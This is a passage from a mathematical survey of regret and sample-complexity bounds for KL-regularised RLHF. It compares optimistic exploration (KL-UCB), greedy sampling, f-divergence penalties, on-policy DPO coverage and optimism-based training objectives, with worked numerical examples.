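$$0 \le J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_x\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta_t,\;\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_t)\rangle - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t).$$

The first term on the right is at most $R_tU_t(\pi^*)$, so the KL penalty of $\pi^*$ is too. As in the proof for the strongest-challenger rule, the learner could have picked $\pi^*$ as its second choice, so the loss of the main policy is at most $R_tU_t(\pi'_t)$.

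### How many comparisons this takes

The elliptical potential lemma now limits how long the enhancer can go on finding uncertain directions. After about $d\log d$ batches (up to a further logarithm in $1/\varepsilon$), $U_t(\pi'_t)$ must have been below a constant at least once. In that batch the main policy loses at most about $\sqrt{d/(\kappa^2m)}$. Batches of $m = d/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons bring this down to $\varepsilon$, and the total is

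$$mT \approx \frac{d^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms. The theorem doesn't require any earlier dataset. (Its printed condition for the number of batches, the smallest $n$ with $n\ge d\log n$, already holds at $n=1$. The proof needs the larger solution.)

With 10 features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.197$, these formulas give 36 batches of about 26,000 comparisons, or about 930,000 in all. With 4,096 features, they give about 43,800 batches, which would take 840 years at one batch per week. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the main policies is good, not necessarily the last one. Identifying a good one takes further judgements, which the total doesn't include.

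Xiong and colleagues also analyse the case $m = 1$, where the learner refits after every comparison. Regret is then of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ up to logarithms, both for the main policy and for the average of the two policies. The guarantee for the average relies on the test in step 3. An enhancer that passes it can be worse than the main policy by at most $2R_tU_t(\pi'_t)$, which limits the loss to people who see its responses. The bound holds for every $\beta$, but its rate is the same as without a penalty.

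### Relying on an existing dataset

Finding the enhancer is the hard part of the algorithm. There is no known closed formula for a neural network's uncertainty, so developers would have to approximate it. Xiong and colleagues discuss one substitute, which is to draw $n$ responses from the main policy and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. The KL divergence from the main policy is then at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.2 for $n=8$. This limits the KL penalty in step 3 but does not measure the benefit.

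A simpler variant of the algorithm always uses the reference model as the second policy. In at least one batch $t_0$, the loss of its main policy is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\kappa^2m}} + R\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_{\text{ref}})]\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\Sigma$ now sums over all comparisons, old and new, and $R$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}/\kappa$. The second term measures how well the data distinguish the optimal policy from the reference model. Without an enhancer that searches for uncertainty, the learner needs a dataset that keeps this term small. The theorem assumes that such a dataset exists and is about as large as the set of new comparisons. Llama 2 roughly fits the assumption on size, with 1.5 million existing comparison pairs and 1.4 million new ones.

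New comparisons still help because they test the difference between the main policy and the reference model, which becomes the difference in the second term as the main policy improves. The process can start without a suitable dataset if the reference model sometimes produces good responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reference model produces C in 1% of its draws, so 4,000 comparisons against it would include about 40 with C, enough to correct the estimate.

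Conditions can be much less favourable for language models. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the KL divergence from the initial model can exceed 25 during training. At 25, a typical response from the trained policy is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as likely under that policy as under the initial model. The initial model would be unlikely to produce such a response, and a dataset sampled from it would be unlikely to contain one. The algorithm with an enhancer is meant for this case.

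### Why small errors count squared

The $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ count makes no use of the penalty's effect on the value of a policy. To see that effect, substitute $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)/Z^*$ into the objective, where $Z^*(x)$ is the normalising constant. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z^*(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

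The loss of a policy is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the Gibbs policy for an estimate $\hat r = r^*+\delta$. For $s$ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_s$ be the Gibbs policy for $r^*+s\delta$, so that $\pi_0=\pi^*$ and $\pi_1=\hat\pi$. For a fixed prompt, define

$$K(s) = \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{s\delta/\beta}\big].$$

Its first derivative is the mean of $\delta/\beta$ under $\pi_s$, and its second derivative is the variance. Writing out the KL divergence and integrating by parts gives

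$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*) = K'(1)-K(1) = \int_0^1 s\,K''(s)\,ds,$$

and therefore

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\delta)\,ds \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\delta).$$

The approximation holds when the errors are small compared with $\beta$, because $\pi_s$ then hardly changes with $s$, and the integral of $s$ is 1/2.

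Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) derive a formula of this kind from the mean value theorem in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They state it as an equality but omit the factor that gives the 1/2. Their proofs need only the upper bound, which still holds.

Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference model gives each probability 1/2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the estimate overvalues one of them by 0.02, the Gibbs policy produces that response 55% of the time and loses 0.0005. An error of 0.04 loses 0.002, four times as much. The penalised objective is curved near its maximum, so a small step away from the maximum lowers it only slightly. Without a penalty, the learner would always choose the overvalued response, and the loss could be as large as the error.

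Only the variance of $\delta$ matters, so the common shift in rewards that comparisons can't determine costs nothing.

The squared formula is an advantage only when the errors are small. If the errors for a prompt span a range of width $D$, their variance is at most $D^2/4$, so the loss is at most $D^2/(8\beta)$. The decomposition used for pessimism and optimism also bounds the loss by $D$. The squared bound is smaller only when $D<8\beta$. At $\beta = 0.02$, the errors must span a range narrower than 0.16 for the penalty to improve the bound.

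### From squared errors to logarithmic regret

Turning this formula into a regret bound requires relating the errors to the data the learner collects. But the learner collects data only from the policy it plays, while the formula involves every $\pi_s$ on the path from $\pi^*$ to that policy. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with optimism. In each round, its algorithm, KL-UCB, fits the reward, adds an exploration bonus to the estimate for every response, and plays the Gibbs policy for the sum.

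With high probability the optimistic reward is nowhere below the true one, so $\delta_t\ge0$ for every response. Moving $s$ from 0 to 1 shifts probability towards responses with larger $\delta_t$. Since $\delta_t$ is never negative, those are also the responses with larger $\delta_t^2$, so the average of $\delta_t^2$ can only rise along the path. It is highest at the policy the learner plays, which gives

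$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\delta_t^2\big].$$

The version that Zhao and colleagues prove has no factor 1/2.

Without optimism the inequality can fail badly. In the example with A, B and C, the greedy learner undervalues C by 3 but samples it only about once in a million draws. Its largest error therefore barely affects the right side, which would be about 0.00004, while the true loss is 1.6.

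For a linear reward, $\delta_t$ is at most $2R_tu_t$, where $u_t$ is the uncertainty of the learner's response in round $t$. Adding up the rounds and applying the potential lemma gives, up to a constant for the difference between expected and realised uncertainty,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \;\lesssim\; \frac{2R_T^2}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^T u_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{4dR_T^2}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

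The lemma bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties, so the proof doesn't need the Cauchy–Schwarz step that introduced $\sqrt T$ in the dueling bandit. If the learner tests a single direction in every round, its uncertainty in that direction after $t$ tests is about $1/\sqrt t$. Over a million rounds, these uncertainties add up to about 2,000, but their squares add up to about 14.

For a class of $N$ reward functions, the theorem bounds regret by a constant times

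$$\frac{d_{\mathcal R}\log(NT/\delta)}{\beta},$$

where $d_{\mathcal R}$ is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up squared uncertainties over $T$ rounds. For linear rewards both $d_{\mathcal R}$ and the logarithm are of order $d\log T$, so regret is of order $d^2(\log T)^2/\beta$.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the $\sqrt T$ in earlier proofs to a discarded difference of KL terms, but this explanation seems incomplete. In the example with two equally good responses, suppose the error of 0.02 comes from an optimistic estimate. Discarding the KL terms raises the bound only from 0.0005 to 0.001. The earlier proofs also replace the first term of the decomposition, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]$, with zero. That term is negative here and nearly cancels the second, so dropping it as well raises the bound to 0.011 and makes the bound proportional to the error instead of its square.

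KL-UCB learns from a noisy reward for each response instead of a comparison, though its designers expect standard dueling techniques to extend the result to comparisons. They also extend the algorithm to tasks with $H$ steps and a KL penalty at each step. The proof changes the optimal policy into the learner's policy one step at a time, so that each change is a separate bandit problem. The regret is still logarithmic but gains a factor of $H^2$.

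### How weak a penalty can be

A regret of order $(\log T)^2/\beta$ means that about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough for a loss of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, where the older analysis needs $1/\varepsilon^2$. For linear rewards and comparison feedback, both counts carry the same factor of $d^2/\kappa^2$. Without that factor and the logarithms, they look like this for $\beta = 0.02$:

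| Target loss $\varepsilon$ | Squared-error analysis, $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | Older analysis, $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two analyses give matching bounds when $\varepsilon = \beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the logarithmic bound grows without limit, so the $\sqrt T$ bound becomes the tighter one. Both apply to the same optimistic algorithm, so a developer doesn't have to decide in advance which case holds.

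The lower bounds in the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues show that this change of rate is real. For $\beta<1/4$ and $\varepsilon<1/256$, they construct problems on which every algorithm needs at least order

$$\min\Big(\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

samples, with direct rewards or with comparisons. So no algorithm can keep the faster rate once $\beta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The upper bound for KL-UCB also contains the eluder dimension, which this lower bound lacks.

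The older bound may well be the relevant one at the scale of actual projects. With 10 features, $\kappa = 0.197$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the factor $d^2/\kappa^2$ is about 2,600, and the two counts meet at about 6.5 million comparisons, while Llama 2 used 1.4 million new ones. The meeting point is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so a stronger penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ lowers it to about 260,000.

### Coverage in place of a bonus

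The same 2024 paper gives a two-stage algorithm for comparisons that reaches the $1/\varepsilon$ rate without optimism, provided the reference model covers the possible responses well.

1. The learner draws pairs of responses from the reference model, about $D^2/\beta^2$ of them, and computes an intermediate Gibbs policy from the judges' choices.
2. It draws about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ more pairs from the intermediate policy, and refits the reward to the data from both stages.

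Both numbers omit a factor of $e^B\log N$, where $B$ bounds the rewards. The coefficient $D^2$ is the largest squared difference between two reward functions on one response, divided by the variance of their difference under the reference model. As usual with comparisons, the definition ignores any constant added to the reward of every response.

The first stage reduces the reward error for every response to at most $\beta$. The intermediate policy's probability for each response is then within a factor of $e^4$, about 55, of the optimal policy's. Data from the intermediate policy therefore cover the responses a good policy would produce, and the second stage can use them to estimate the reward more precisely. Only the first stage depends on $D^2$, so coverage adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it.

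In the example with A, B and C, where each response has its own unrelated reward, $D^2$ is about 25. At $\beta=0.1$, the first stage needs about 2,500 comparisons times the omitted factor. If the reference model produced C only once in a million draws, $D^2$ would be about 250,000 and the first stage would need at least 25 million comparisons. The number of comparisons an optimistic learner needs doesn't depend on $D^2$, because the learner assigns C a high reward and raises the probability of sampling C.

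This result also makes it plausible that the KL penalty itself provides some exploration, an idea that later work on greedy sampling develops.

### Penalties other than KL

The squared-error argument needs a penalty that makes the objective curved, and KL isn't the only one. In Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, the penalty on a policy is

$$D_f(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(w(y))\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

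for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(w)=w\log w$ gives the usual KL penalty. One reason to look further is that policies trained with KL can still exploit errors in the reward. Adding a chi-squared term, $(w-1)^2$, makes large departures much more expensive. Raising the probability of a response that is already 50 times as likely as under the reference model has a marginal price, $f'(50)$, of 4.9 under KL and 103 with the extra term, both in units of $\beta$.

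The optimal policy for a reward $r$ becomes

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;h\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda_r(x)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $h$ is the inverse of $f'$ and $\lambda_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For this formula the theory requires an invertible $f'$ that is undefined at zero, so every response keeps some probability. This rules out total variation and the chi-squared penalty on its own.

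The first algorithm of Wu and colleagues uses comparisons throughout. Each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy, then refits the reward. It adds to each response's reward a bonus equal to the average uncertainty in comparing that response with responses from the current policy. Its regret has the same form as that of KL-UCB, multiplied by a constant $C_f$, the largest value of $h'/h$. This ratio equals $1/(w f''(w))$ and measures how sensitive a response's probability is to an error in its reward.

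| Penalty | $f(w)$ | Reaction to an error | $C_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $w\log w$ | 1 | 1 |
| KL with chi-squared term | $w\log w+(w-1)^2$ | $1/(1+2w)$ | Below 1 |
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$ | $-\log w$ | $w$ | At least 1 |

The differences between these constants can be much larger or much smaller than the last column suggests. For forward KL, $C_f$ is the largest factor by which any policy in the class raises a response's probability. If one response goes from 1% to 50%, the constant is at least 50. For the mixed penalty, $C_f$ is close to 1 if a policy almost eliminates some response, because $w$ is then near zero. In that case the bound hardly improves on the one for KL.

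Computing the bonus requires a search over reward functions in every round, so Wu and colleagues propose a second algorithm that avoids this search. In up to half of the rounds, on average, it draws both responses from a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,h'$, which favours responses whose probabilities would change a lot if the estimated reward were wrong. In the other rounds, it draws one response from a version of this policy tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones, in case the current estimate is far off. The final policy's loss shrinks like $d/(\beta T)$, but this guarantee is asymptotic, with no stated number of comparisons after which it holds.

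In small simulations with 25 features and 10 responses, the second algorithm beat the optimistic one, and greedy sampling was competitive with both. The mixed penalty led to smaller losses than KL, as expected from its constant. But each loss compares a policy with the optimum of its own penalised objective, so a smaller loss doesn't mean that people would prefer the responses.

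## When sampling without an exploration bonus is enough

An optimistic learner needs an exploration bonus for every response. Unless the reward is linear, computing the bonus requires a search over all the reward functions that still fit the data. Greedy sampling avoids this search by fitting the reward and sampling from the Gibbs policy for that estimate. In a bandit without a KL penalty, a greedy learner can permanently abandon the better option after one unlucky draw. A KL penalty prevents this. Work from 2025 and 2026 proves that greedy sampling with the penalty also has logarithmic regret, but with a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

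### How the penalty causes exploration

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The normalising constant of a Gibbs policy then lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, so for any two reward functions $r$ and $r'$,

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}, \qquad e^{-2/\beta}\le\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{r'}(y\mid x)}\le e^{2/\beta}.$$

If true and estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, a greedy learner produces every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference model does, even when it badly underestimates the response's reward. The optimal policy is also a Gibbs policy, so it produces any response at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times as often as the learner does, and it can't depend on responses that the learner never samples. Without the KL penalty, the best policy is usually deterministic, and the ratio between the probabilities that two candidate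 policies give a response can be infinite. If rewards range from 0 to $B$, the exponents become $-B/\beta$ and $2B/\beta$.

The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* draws one response from the greedy policy and the other from the reference model, then refits the reward to all comparisons so far. Sampling from the reference model matters in the example with responses A, B and C, where the greedy policy almost never produces C but the reference model produces it often enough to correct the reward estimate.

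### From bounded ratios to logarithmic regret

The paper's regret bound for this algorithm still depends on the eluder dimension. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes this dependence with a short proof. The proof is easiest to follow when the learner sees a noisy reward for each response.

1. By the squared-error argument for KL-penalised objectives, the loss in round $t$ is at most $S_t/\beta$. Here $S_t$ is the average squared error of the estimate $\hat r_t$ under some Gibbs policy "between" the learner's policy and the optimal one.
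2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate fits the policies that generated the data:
$$\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[(\hat r_t-r^*)^2\big]\le 72\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta},$$
where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Every earlier policy $\pi_i$ gives each response at least $e^{-2/\beta}$ times the probability that the in-between policy gives it. So $S_t$ is at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the error under any of them, and averaging over the $t-1$ earlier rounds gives
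$$S_t\le\frac{72\,e^{2/\beta}}{t-1}\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$
3. Summing $1/(t-1)$ over the rounds gives about $\log T$, so
$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le\frac1\beta\Big[1+72\,e^{2/\beta}(1+\log T)\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}\Big].$$

KL-UCB needs optimism to relate the loss to errors under the policy it plays. Here the bounded ratio relates the loss to errors under all the earlier policies, so it doesn't matter which responses the learner drew. For Bradley–Terry comparisons the bound has the same order, $\tfrac1\beta e^{2/\beta}\log T\log(NT/\delta)$.

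The bound for greedy sampling still depends on the number of features $d$, even without the eluder dimension. A linear class contains infinitely many reward functions, so the proof has to replace it with a fine grid, and the logarithm of the grid's size is of order $d\log T$. The resulting regret bound is of order $d(\log T)^2e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, compared with $d^2(\log T)^2/\beta$ for KL-UCB.

For comparisons against the reference model, the exponent $2/\beta$ is twice as large as it needs to be. Only the variance of the error $\delta_t=\hat r_t-r^*$ affects the loss. If $\pi'$ is the in-between policy, then

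$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi'}(\delta_t)\;\le\; e^{1/\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\delta_t)\;\le\; e^{1/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\delta_t(y)-\delta_t(y'))^2\big].$$

The right side contains exactly the errors that past comparisons control, so $e^{1/\beta}$ can replace $e^{2/\beta}$ in the regret bound. The inequality holds for any $\pi_i$, so a learner that drew every pair from the reference model would have the same guarantee. The proof does not use any improvement in the sampling policy. The offline theorem in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* is consistent with this. For a fixed dataset that covers the reference model's responses, it requires about $e^{2/\beta}\log(N/\delta)/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons and no pessimism.

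### How far the guarantee reaches

The factor $e^{2/\beta}$ is 7.4 at $\beta=1$, about $4.9\times10^8$ at $\beta=0.1$, and about $2.7\times10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.02$, the upper end of the range that worked best for InstructGPT. The smaller exponent reduces the last two to about 22,000 and $5\times10^{21}$. The other constants are also large. With $\beta=1$, five candidate reward functions and $\delta=0.05$, the printed bound exceeds the trivial limit of 2 per round for the first 140,000 rounds.

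*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether an exponential factor is necessary. A two-response example, similar to the one Xie and colleagues used for online DPO, shows that it is necessary in the worst case. The rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference model produces the better response with probability $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. The optimal policy produces it almost always and has a value of about 1/2. An optimistic learner would sample the better response immediately. A greedy learner that starts with equal reward estimates loses about 1/2 per round until it samples that response, which takes about 74 comparisons at $\beta=0.1$ and 36 billion at $\beta=0.02$.

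Real projects seem to be far from this worst case. Zhao and colleagues point out that a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. This would be impossible if the reference model almost never produced good responses. The theorem allows for any reference model, so its result doesn't improve when the reference model is good.

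Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a bound for greedy sampling without the exponential factor. Their proof uses only the curvature of the penalty instead of the Gibbs formula, so it covers every strongly convex penalty, and their preference model also allows intransitive preferences. Regret is of order

$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}},$$

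where $C_{\min}$ depends on the available responses and must be positive, which is an assumption about how well their features cover all directions. With 10 features, $d^4$ is 10,000, far below $e^{2/\beta}$ at $\beta=0.1$. With 4,096 features it is about $2.8\times10^{14}$, and a small $C_{\min}$ makes the bound larger still.

### Greedy sampling compared with optimism

KL-UCB learns from rewards, but *When Greedy Sampling Explores* adds a version for Bradley–Terry comparisons. Up to logarithms and the size of the reward class, both versions have regret of order

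$$\min\Big(\frac{d_{\mathcal R}}{\beta},\;\sqrt{d_{\mathcal R}T}\Big),$$

where $d_{\mathcal R}$ is the eluder dimension. The greedy bound is smaller than the first term when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is below $d_{\mathcal R}$. For linear rewards $d_{\mathcal R}$ is about $d\log T$, so leaving out constants, the condition is $e^{2/\beta}<d$, or $\beta>2/\log d$. That means $\beta$ above 0.87 for 10 features and above 0.24 for 4,096.

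| $\beta$ | $e^{2/\beta}$ | Smaller bound with 10 features | Smaller bound with 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | Greedy | Greedy |
| 0.5 | 55 | Optimistic | Greedy |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | Optimistic | Greedy |
| 0.1 | $4.9\times10^8$ | Optimistic | Optimistic |
| 0.02 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ | Optimistic | Optimistic |

As $\beta$ falls further, the optimistic bound levels off at $\sqrt{d_{\mathcal R}T}$, while the greedy bound keeps growing.

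The same paper tests the trade-off on a small synthetic problem with 3 prompts, 3 responses and 5 candidate reward functions. The algorithms saw rewards instead of comparisons, and each ran for 5,000 rounds with 10 random seeds, at ten values of $\beta$ from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. As the penalty weakened, greedy sampling tended to get stuck on poor responses, and KL-UCB overtook it.

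The results agree with the theory in direction, but greedy sampling did better than its bound suggests. Five reward functions form only ten pairs, so the eluder dimension is at most about $10\log T$. The greedy bound is therefore the smaller of the two only when $\beta$ is above roughly 0.87, which is true in two of the ten settings.

Another simulation gives the opposite ranking under a strong penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* compared greedy sampling with two sizes of exploration bonus at $\beta=1$, using Bradley–Terry comparisons, 25 features and 6 responses. Regret grew at a similar rate for all three learners, but greedy sampling ended with slightly more. The bounds would have favoured greedy sampling, because $e^2=7.4$ is smaller than the number of features. These bounds describe how regret depends on $\beta$ in the worst case and are too loose to predict which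 method will have lower regret on a given problem.

### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that KL-penalised regret makes greedy learning look slower than it is. It keeps charging the learner until every probability in the policy is right. Kang instead counts only the response $\hat y(x)$ with the highest estimated reward. The loss is then

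$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[r^*(x,y^*(x))-r^*(x,\hat y(x))\big],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the truly best response. In the example with A, B and C, this loss is zero once the learner ranks C first, even if its estimates for A and B are still wrong. Under this measure, the expected total regret of greedy sampling stays below a constant however long it runs. With a fixed dataset drawn from the reference model, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough.

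The theorem assumes that the reward class is compact and contains the true reward, and that the maximum-likelihood fit is exact. It also assumes that, under every reward function in the class, each prompt has a single best response whose reward exceeds every other response's by at least a fixed margin. A reward function that picks a wrong response then predicts the judges' choices worse than the true reward does, with an average log-likelihood lower by at least a fixed amount $\gamma_0$. The chance that such a function still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

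For linear rewards, the margin condition leaves little to learn. If one weight vector ranks $a$ first and another ranks $b$ first, any continuous path between them passes through a vector with a tie for first. A connected set of weight vectors can therefore satisfy the condition only if they all agree on the best response to every prompt, which leaves the learner nothing to find out. A finite set of candidate vectors can satisfy it, but for text the margin is as doubtful an assumption as the reward gap that APPO requires.

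The constant also depends on $\beta$, because greedy sampling can make informative pairs rarer. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the proof accounts for this by dividing $\gamma_0$ by $e^{4B/\beta}$, and the number of rounds needed grows with the square of that factor. With $B=\beta=1$ and $\gamma_0=0.1$, the time scale in the bound is about 277 million rounds.

In Kang's simulation, total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. The simulation used the same kind of linear problem, with 25 weights, 6 responses and fairly strong penalties ($\beta$ equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/3). Kang searched through 47 random instances for one in which the best response always led by at least 0.2. In that instance the smallest lead was 0.27 and the average was 1.9, so the test covers well-separated responses. As Kang notes, the fitted class violated the margin condition because it included all-zero weights,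 under which every response ties.

The measure is useful to a developer who uses the reward model to rank finished responses. It is less informative for a developer who releases the Gibbs policy, and the measure omits the penalty that keeps a policy away from responses with overestimated rewards.

### Coverage that improves during training

The regret proof for greedy sampling does not account for the better data collected in later rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this benefit for on-policy DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, trains on that batch, and repeats with the updated policy.

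Their policies have the form $\pi_w\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\langle w,\phi\rangle)$, so the target is $w^*=\theta^*/\beta$, with length at most $R$. They measure coverage through features. If $V(\pi)$ is the average covariance of $\phi$ under the policy's responses, the coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi)$. A large value means that $\pi$ rarely shows differences that matter under the optimal policy. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coefficient among policies whose weights are within $r$ of $w^*$. After a batch of $n$ comparisons, the error bound changes from $r_k$ to

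$$r_{k+1}=\sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}},$$

where $A$ collects constants and a logarithm. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative.

With $R=5$, worst-case coverage $C(r)=e^{2r}$, and batches of size $n=A\,e^{10}$, the first batch reduces the error from 5 to 1, which lowers the coverage coefficient from about 22,000 to 7.4. The second batch reduces the error to 0.018 and the third to 0.007, close to the limit for this batch size. If all three batches came from the reference model, the same formula would give an error of 0.58.

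On-policy DPO needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2 + C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in $w$. Kim and colleagues prove that learners restricted to pairs from the reference model need on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO, like the two-stage algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, therefore adds a coverage term to the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term instead of multiplying that term by coverage.

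Improvement starts only if the first batch is large enough for $C(R)$. When $\theta^*$ has length 1, $R$ is $1/\beta$ and the worst-case coefficient is $e^{2/\beta}$, the same factor as in the greedy regret bound, though the actual coefficient may be much smaller. The analysis also requires the optimal policy's responses to vary in every feature direction, and $A$ grows as that variation shrinks. Weak penalties can make this variation small. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ produces the worse one about once in 22,000 draws. Even in favourable conditions, with 10 features, $R=5$ and $\beta=0.2$, $A$ exceeds 7 million, so each batch in the example would contain more than 150 billion comparisons.

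Kim's group also trained language models, using reward models instead of human judges. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta=0.05$, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic chat benchmark, from 32.0% to 45.4%. Three epochs of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. On a summarisation task with Pythia-1.4B, performance improved over five rounds of on-policy training but declined after the first epoch of off-policy training. However, the on-policy run received new labels in every round while the off-policy run reused those from the first, so the summarisation result combines the effects of better coverage and five times as many labels.

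Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on coverage by adding deliberate exploration. Half of each batch still comes from the current policy, and the rest comes from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. The learner computes this distribution before training so that no prompt-response pair remains too uncertain. Two rounds of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are then enough, regardless of the reference model's coverage. The method needs neither a reward estimate nor a bonus during training, but computing the distribution requires a separate optimisation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for text.

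## Optimism built into the training objective

Optimistic algorithms have much better bounds than greedy sampling when the KL penalty is weak. However, they need a confidence bound for every response, and nobody knows how to compute one for a large neural network. In May 2024, three groups proposed methods that instead add a term to the training loss that favours optimistic rewards, so the learner never has to calculate its uncertainty.

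### Why a large network has no usable confidence bound

The covariance matrix relies on fixed features. When developers train the whole network, the features change at every step and the matrix goes out of date. Treating all the network's parameters as the unknown weights doesn't help, because a model with 8 billion parameters would need a matrix with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries.

The more general measure is the largest disagreement between reward functions that still fit the data. Computing it would require searching for two reward networks that fit the data for each of about $10^{470}$ responses. Mei and colleagues note that confidence intervals have had limited success with deep networks.

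### Trading likelihood against achievable value

Write $J(r,\pi)$ for the KL-penalised objective under a reward function $r$, and $J^*(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ for the best value any policy could achieve if $r$ were true. An optimistic learner looks for the highest $J^*$ among the reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. With $\ell(r)$ for the log-likelihood of the comparisons, it can turn this constraint into a penalty:

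$$\max_r J^*(r)\ \text{ subject to }\ \ell(r)\ge\max_{r'}\ell(r')-b \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \max_r\big[\ell(r)+\alpha J^*(r)\big].$$

The weight $\alpha>0$ takes over the role of the confidence radius. A larger $\alpha$ lets the learner give up more likelihood for a higher value. Kumar and Becker used the same idea in 1982 to design adaptive controllers.

In the earlier example, with 100 comparisons of $a$ with $c$ and four of $b$ with $c$, the log-likelihood reflects the uncertainty in each reward. Raising the reward of $a$ by 0.5 above its maximum-likelihood value lowers the log-likelihood by 2.7, while the same increase for $b$ lowers it by only 0.09. The optimistic term therefore raises the reward of $b$ much more easily than that of $a$, even though no one has computed an error bound for either.

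### How DPO removes the reward model

The combined objective still contains a maximisation over policies inside $J^*$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, offers a way to remove it. DPO starts from the formula for the Gibbs policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x),$$

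where $Z_r(x)$ is the normalising constant. Every policy that gives each response some probability is thus the Gibbs policy of some reward, and its log-probability ratio to the reference model is that reward up to a shift. At $\beta=0.1$, a model that produces a response twice as often as the reference model has implicitly raised its reward by 0.069.

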